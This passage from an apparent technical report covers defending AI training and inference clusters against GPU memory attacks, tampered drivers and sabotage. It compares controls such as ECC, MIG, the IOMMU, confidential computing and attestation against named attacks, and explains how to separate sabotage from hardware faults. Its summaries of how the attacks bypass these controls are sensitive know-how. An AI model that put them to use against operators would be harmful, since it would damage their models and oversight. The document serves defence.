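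The protection varies by GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, so multiple H100s must exchange data securely through the host. The B100, from the next generation, encrypts both. Existing GPU programs run unchanged, but on a single H100 they are slowed mainly by encrypted transfers between host and GPU and by an extra delay whenever the processor starts a calculation on the GPU. A job that keeps its data on one card should therefore lose little speed, while training across many H100s could lose much more, because the GPUs constantly exchange corrections to the weights.

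In the example of 540 people, confidential computing would restrict the 40 administrators but not the 20 developers, whose code runs inside the protected virtual machine. The administrators could still shut the machine down.

Lin and colleagues argue that confidential computing would also have prevented GPUHammer, because NVIDIA assigns whole GPUs to a confidential virtual machine, so the victim's data never shares GPU memory with another tenant's. Any unshared GPU offers the same protection, with or without encryption. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but if a bit of the encrypted data flips, the hardware decrypts it into wrong numbers, and detecting the error requires a separate integrity check. GPUBreach works without another tenant on the GPU, and Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential computing on it as unknown.

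### What attestation can show

A model's owner can demand attestation, a signed report of a confidential machine's hardware and software, before loading the model onto it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how the GPU signs its report. Each GPU holds a secret in its fuses, tiny components that the manufacturer sets permanently, and combines it with measurements of its firmware to produce the signing key. A chain of five certificates connects the signature to NVIDIA. The report identifies the firmware and driver versions, which the owner compares with the expected ones. The processor supplies a similar report about the virtual machine, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed.

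A valid report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU started with the expected firmware and driver. It would expose a substituted driver if the measurements covered it, but it doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. A driver that GPUBreach can exploit would pass because it is the unmodified version NVIDIA released. The owner therefore needs an up-to-date list of acceptable versions as well as a valid signature.

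The measurements also describe the software only as it was at launch. GPUBreach changed NVIDIA's matrix library in memory after the library had loaded, so a report on the loaded software would not have revealed the change. Attestation also cannot distinguish a good training script from a harmful one that the developer has approved.

The scheme depends on keeping the signing keys secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from confidential machines with Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including keys for signing attestation reports. They showed that such keys could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. The attack requires physical access to the server, which data centre workers and intruders could get but ordinary remote users could not.

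In 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate briefly disturbed the power supply of the chip used in the A100 and changed fuses that NVIDIA had locked. The purpose was to unlock memory on a mining card, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. The work shows that physical access can defeat a lock that software cannot open, though it was not an attack on confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with the later Hopper generation.

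### What ECC costs and why it is still useful

Error correction (ECC) protects a GPU's memory in any of these arrangements. Lin and colleagues found that ECC on the A6000 took 6.5 per cent of the memory, or about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes, and up to 12 per cent of the memory bandwidth. It slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 per cent. The tasks came from MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests, and covered only inference, so the slowdown for training may differ.

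Switching ECC off would make an attack much easier, even though GPUThor got past it on the A6000. ECC should still stop the earlier attacks, and it lengthened GPUThor's takeover from about a minute to days, which gives an operator time to notice an unusual number of memory repairs.

Most double-bit flips cause a crash when error-correcting code (ECC) is on. If it is off, the corrupted data could enter the model unnoticed, which is worse for an operator who cares about the model's quality.

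Better protection would require changes to the hardware or driver. *GPUThor* suggests codes that can correct several bit flips at once. Lin and colleagues propose attaching an authentication code to page tables, which would reveal a changed entry regardless of how many bits had flipped. They also describe how the driver could obstruct GPUBreach by using fewer small memory pages. The attack would then need 16 to 256 times as much memory, more than most GPUs have, but some access to data shared between the host and the GPU could become up to 256 times slower.

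Operators who rely on error counts also have to protect the tool that collects them. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that publishes a GPU's temperature, load and error events. An outsider could crash it by sending many requests at once. Researchers at Lava found the program open to the internet on more than 2,000 servers, covering over 12,000 GPUs. About a quarter of those servers exposed the vulnerable pages. An attacker could crash the monitoring before flipping bits, although no such case is known.

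### The IOMMU, drivers and firmware

The IOMMU limits what a hijacked GPU can do to the host. Andrew Kwong, one of the GDDRHammer researchers, says in *new rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running nvidia gpus* (2026) that manufacturers leave it off by default for compatibility and because translating addresses slows the system somewhat. Even when the IOMMU is on, Linux can run it in a mode that passes a device's requests through without restricting them, and OSG tells its members to verify that it is enforcing the limits.

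A driver update could close the route that GPUBreach took to the host, and it can also fix flaws unrelated to Rowhammer. NVIDIA's bulletin of May 2026 lists CVE-2026-24187, rated 8.8 out of 10, in which the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. In a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company with GPU servers at a financial firm asks NVIDIA whether it must install the fix on a network with no outside connection, since an attacker needs local access. A cluster with many users should still get the fix, because disconnection keeps out intruders from the internet but not insiders, and every user who can run a job may have local access.

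Firmware verification checks code that starts before the driver. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* describes the H100's secure boot, which blocks malicious replacements by letting only verified firmware and software initialise the GPU. Secure boot does not find flaws in firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The server's main board and network cards also need their own checks. None of the published GPU memory attacks replaces firmware, so secure boot would not have stopped them.

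### Controls against the published attacks

In the table below, "tested" means that researchers carried out the attack with the control in place, and "argued" means that the conclusion follows from how the attack and the control work. Researchers have tested only the cases where a control fails, so every case where one succeeds is argued. This includes ECC's success against the earlier attacks, because Lin and colleagues left attacks on cards with ECC enabled to later work. The GPUHammer column covers damage to a neighbour's weights, and the other columns cover control of the host. GPUThor has two columns because the IOMMU stops only one of its two methods.

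| Control | GPUHammer | GDDRHammer, GeForge | GPUBreach | GPUThor, detected errors | GPUThor, silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU per job | stops it (argued) | fails (tested) | fails (tested) | fails (tested) | fails (tested) |
| MIG | stops it (argued) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Virtual GPUs taking turns | unknown | unknown | stops it (argued) | unknown | unknown |
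| Confidential computing | stops it (argued) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| ECC | stops it (argued) | stops it (argued) | stops it (argued) | fails (tested) | fails (tested) |
| IOMMU | fails (argued) | stops it (argued) | fails (tested) | stops it (argued) | fails (tested) |
| Driver checks on data from the GPU | fails (argued) | fails (argued) | stops it (argued) | fails (argued) | stops it (argued) |

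## Telling sabotage from faulty hardware

When a training run crashes or produces wrong results, faulty hardware is a much more likely cause than an attacker. Large clusters break down several times a day, and about once a week a chip returns a wrong number without an error message. Automated checks can find many of these errors but don't show what caused them. Investigators who suspect sabotage also need evidence linking the errors to an account, a job or altered software.

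### How often clusters fail without an attacker

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 training job, which used up to 16,384 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of those stops, 47 were for planned work such as maintenance and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops (35 per cent, although the paper's table gives 30.1), GPU memory 72 and software bugs 54. Meta attributed six, or 1.4 per cent, to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. It lists silent corruption among suspected hardware problems, so it may not have confirmed all six.

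An attacker who crashed this job once a day would have added 54 stops, as many as software bugs caused, and raised the number of unexpected stops by only 13 per cent. The attacker would have gained little, because software restarted the job after almost every stop and the job still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

Meta's six cases include only corruption that stopped the job. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built checks into ByteDance's training jobs to also find corruption that doesn't. In 35 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), the checks found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million in Meta's run. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance's rate would mean an incident every five days. The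 true rate may be higher, because for some calculations the checks examined only a sample.

Other companies' figures are harder to convert. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, but the number of chips is not given. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices but does not give a time period.

Stress tests before installation can't rule out later faults, because chips also wear out. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and about 40 per cent appeared around a year after deployment. A GPU that starts to miscalculate after working normally for a year is therefore no reason to suspect sabotage.

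### From an alarm to a suspect

A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would produce about 74 silent errors a year at ByteDance's rate. If one such cluster in ten suffered one act of sabotage a year, and the checks caught every error and every attack, about one alarm in 740 would come from a saboteur. Even if every cluster suffered one attack a year, the share would be only one in 75. Investigating every alarm as a crime would waste most of the effort and cast suspicion on innocent staff.

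The location of recurring errors is a better clue. Lei and colleagues could reproduce all of their incidents on the same GPUs, as one would expect if the chips were damaged. An operator can run a different job on the suspect machine and the failed job on other machines. If the errors stay with the machine, hardware is the likely cause. If they follow the job, its container image or a user's account, the operator has to look for a bug or tampering.

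Two kinds of attack could make this test misleading. A tampered driver stays with its server, so the operator should also try the GPU in another server. Rowhammer bit flips stay with the card because they depend on its weak memory cells, but they should occur only while the attacker's program is running. If a replacement card starts to fail while the same user's jobs are running, the card is probably not at fault.

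A rerun without errors doesn't rule out faulty hardware, because real faults come and go. On one GPU that had already shown silent errors, Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint; the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. *Silent data corruption*, a reference page on a researcher's website, advises going back to a checkpoint and treating a repeated loss spike as a likely sign of a hardware fault. But bad data or altered code would explain a repeated spike at least as well, especially if it returns at exactly the same step.

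The pattern of wrong numbers can also help distinguish sabotage from faulty hardware. In one ByteDance case, errors appeared in groups of four at regular intervals, and the team traced them to a single calculating unit on the chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) catalogues such patterns from three million hours of simulated faults in a data-centre GPU. Errors that match a catalogued pattern would point towards faulty hardware, though an attacker with enough control could imitate one.

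A link between an account and faulty machines becomes convincing only when it repeats across several faults. Suppose a typical account is active on 5 per cent of the machines on any day. The chance that it was active on all three machines just before three unrelated faults is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Among the 540 people in the earlier example, the chance that somebody fits by coincidence is still 6.5 per cent. After five faults, that chance falls to about 0.02 per cent. Administrators would fit much more often because they log in to failing machines, so investigators should count only activity before the first error.

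### Checking a model in use

An operator can check a served model by comparing a hash of its working copy with a reference hash. *BridgeHammer* (2026), a study of graphics processors built into PC chips, tested such a check just before the model began to answer requests. The check detected the damage from the study's Rowhammer attack, but it ran only once per deployment, so it would miss any bit that flipped later.

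*FATCAT* (2026) recommends repeating the hash check on the model's weights while the model is running. Hashing all the weights before every answer would slow the service, so the paper suggests checking at intervals, in idle moments or only in the most sensitive layers. With hourly checks, a damaged weight would stay in use for half an hour on average. An attacker who can write to GPU memory freely and knows the schedule could restore the original value just before each check, so checking at unpredictable times is safer. The reference hash should also be kept on a separate system, so that someone with root access to the server cannot replace it.

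Hashes of the weights don't cover other data in memory. The GPUBreach attack, for example, altered NVIDIA's matrix library and left the weights unchanged. The intermediate results that serving software keeps for later requests also need their own check. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of these results when the software stores it and again at every reuse. If the hashes differ, the software discards the block and recalculates it. The paper argues that a fast, forgeable hash is sufficient because bit flips change only a few bits. That is reasonable for hardware faults and Rowhammer, but not for an attacker who controls all of the GPU's memory and could choose data that produces the expected hash.

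Running fixed test inputs and comparing the answers with known ones checks the whole system, including the library. These tests miss damage that affects only other inputs, and fast16's changes affected only certain inputs. Many hardware faults also depend on the numbers being processed. On eight faulty ByteDance machines, the manufacturer's diagnostic tests took hours and found only two of the faults. Meta tests its whole fleet during maintenance, but a full round takes 45 to 60 days. It also runs very short tests alongside normal work, and these cover the fleet in days.

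### Why training is harder to check

Because training changes the weights at every step, operators have no fixed hash to check them against, so they often monitor the loss and the gradients, the corrections that each step makes to the weights. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, this monitoring found only 25 per cent of the faulty GPUs. When the team deliberately injected errors, monitoring the loss caught 16 per cent of them, on average 127 steps late.

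Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent corruption, because the GPUs were miscalculating and their memory then stored the wrong results without error. Lei and colleagues, however, found one bit flip in GPU memory that raised no ECC alarm. The counts are still worth recording because they can warn of a Rowhammer attack. Uncorrectable errors alone don't prove an attack, because they are common. GPU memory faults stopped the Llama 3 training job once every 18 hours on average.

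Comparing copies of the weights can partly substitute for a reference hash. Training usually divides each batch among several groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the weights. The copies should be identical after the groups combine their corrections, so a different hash reveals that a copy was changed, by a person or by a fault. But if a wrong correction enters before the groups combine them, every copy contains the same error and the hashes match. Some of the training state may also have no second copy. Meta, for instance, saved memory by dividing the optimizer state (the record of recent corrections that guides the next ones) among the GPUs.

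Another method checks the arithmetic. Suppose a GPU multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying the first matrix by the row totals of the second, 11 and 15, gives the same totals (1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93). If the GPU returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 instead of 41, which reveals the error.

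Rounding in BF16 produces differences large enough to hide such errors, so Lei and colleagues add up the more precise 32-bit numbers that the GPU uses internally before it rounds the result. Training often calculates the same intermediate result twice to save memory, so their software also compares the two. This comparison caught 12 of the 18 incidents, including the flipped bit that ECC missed. Together, all the checks slowed production training by 0.86 per cent. The checks are harder to add elsewhere because training usually relies on manufacturers' closed libraries, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out.

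These checks would probably detect some sabotage as well. One of ByteDance's alarms came from a software bug that overwrote memory, which looked just like a hardware fault. But arithmetic checks cannot detect wrong inputs. If somebody has altered a weight beforehand, the GPU multiplies the wrong number correctly both times, so the results match.

### Repeating work on independent machines

The strongest check repeats part of the training elsewhere and compares the results bit by bit. This works only if healthy machines always produce identical results. They often don't, because the order of additions affects rounding, and thousands of GPUs may add their corrections in a different order each time. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

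ByteDance fixes the order of its calculations and communications, which Zheng and colleagues say changes the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. When something looks wrong, their system divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares hashes of the results. If the hashes differ, comparison with a third set of machines can show which half is wrong. The system found all the known faulty GPUs in the team's comparison and 91 per cent of the errors the team injected.

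The method assumes that at least one set of machines is healthy, or that faulty sets go wrong in different ways. That is a good assumption for worn-out chips but a poor one for sabotage. Altered code in a shared container image would make both halves of the cluster produce the same wrong answer, as fast16 would have done by spreading to neighbouring PCs. The machines that repeat the work therefore need different administrators, separate logins and software built independently from reviewed code. Even then, both sets would produce the same wrong answer if the harmful change had passed review.

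Such a check can repeat only a sample of the work. Meta describes repeating randomly chosen steps on "shadow nodes" and halting the run if the results differ. In one arrangement Meta used for Llama 3, 128 groups of 128 GPUs each processed part of every batch. A spare group would add 0.8 per cent to the hardware and could repeat one randomly chosen group's work at every step. If one group's results were wrong at every step, the spare would find the fault after 128 steps on average. If they were wrong only once in 1,000 steps, it would take 128,000 steps on average. The first comparison would reveal tampering that affected every group at every step, provided the spare group had not been tampered with. These figures exclude the considerable work of sending the current weights and data to the spare group.

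### Responding to suspected sabotage

Operators usually respond to a faulty machine by removing it and restarting from a checkpoint, which can destroy evidence of an attack. Llama 3's operators had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days because automation handled everything else. A restart would have erased any change made to a program only in memory. Evidence of a hardware fault can also disappear. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it passed every test, but the fault returned a month later.

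Investigators should therefore preserve evidence first. They need the login, scheduler and hardware logs, the exact container image and settings, and a copy of the memory of the suspect servers and their GPUs. Copying the memory of all 16,384 GPUs, at 80 gigabytes each, would mean saving about 1,300 terabytes, which would take about 11 minutes at the 2 terabytes a second that Meta's storage could sustain. Copying the memory of a few suspect servers is much easier, and automation could do it before each restart. An attacker with root access might falsify the copy, so investigators still need the separate logs that administrators cannot erase.

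The operator next isolates the machines by cutting their network connections and stopping the scheduler from using them, but leaves them switched on until the copy is complete. If an attack is still under way, isolation may have to come before a full copy. The investigators should also talk outside the team's usual channels, since the ByteDance intern's former colleagues say he used the group chat to follow their search for the fault.

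Isolating the suspect machines also lets training continue on the others during the investigation. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance removes the suspect group of machines and resumes training within an hour, then identifies the faulty GPU separately. If the operator suspects sabotage, it must confirm that the remaining machines don't have the same altered software before resuming training.

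To find out when the damage began, investigators load an old checkpoint on clean machines, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint and compare the result with the saved one. The first mismatch shows the interval in which something went wrong. Later intervals may match again, because a correct calculation that starts from a damaged checkpoint carries the damage forward. Everything saved from the first mismatch onward is therefore suspect. If the calculations don't run in a fixed order, small differences are normal and the comparison can reveal only large damage.

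Training can then resume from the last checkpoint that investigators have verified, on servers reinstalled from a trusted copy. The newest checkpoint from before the loss jumped may not be safe, because the loss often reacts late. Meta writes that the effects of subtle errors can take weeks or months to appear. Before the run restarts, the operator has to replace every password, access key and open session that could reach it, or an intruder may return. The operator can replace other credentials stored on the affected machines later, but has to create the new ones on a clean computer.

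### What a rollback costs

A rollback discards all the work since the chosen checkpoint. The table gives the loss for 16,384 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding idle time during the investigation. The last column assumes that the operator rolls back after each of the 74 silent errors expected in a year.

| Age of last verified checkpoint | Computing time lost | Cost | Share of a 54-day run | Share of a year lost to 74 rollbacks |
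|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 98,304 GPU-hours | $197,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 72 hours | 1,179,648 GPU-hours | $2.4 million | 5.6% | 61% |

A single 72-hour rollback is expensive but bearable for a large developer. Rolling back that far after every alarm would make training almost impossible, and an attacker could exploit such a rule by deliberately triggering alarms. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help unless the operator also verifies them. Verifying them by repeating all the work would double the computing bill, so a developer will usually check a sample and accept some risk that a "verified" checkpoint is damaged. After an ordinary hardware fault, the newest checkpoint that passes these checks is usually good enough. Evidence of tampering justifies going back further, to a checkpoint saved before the suspect account or software could access the run.
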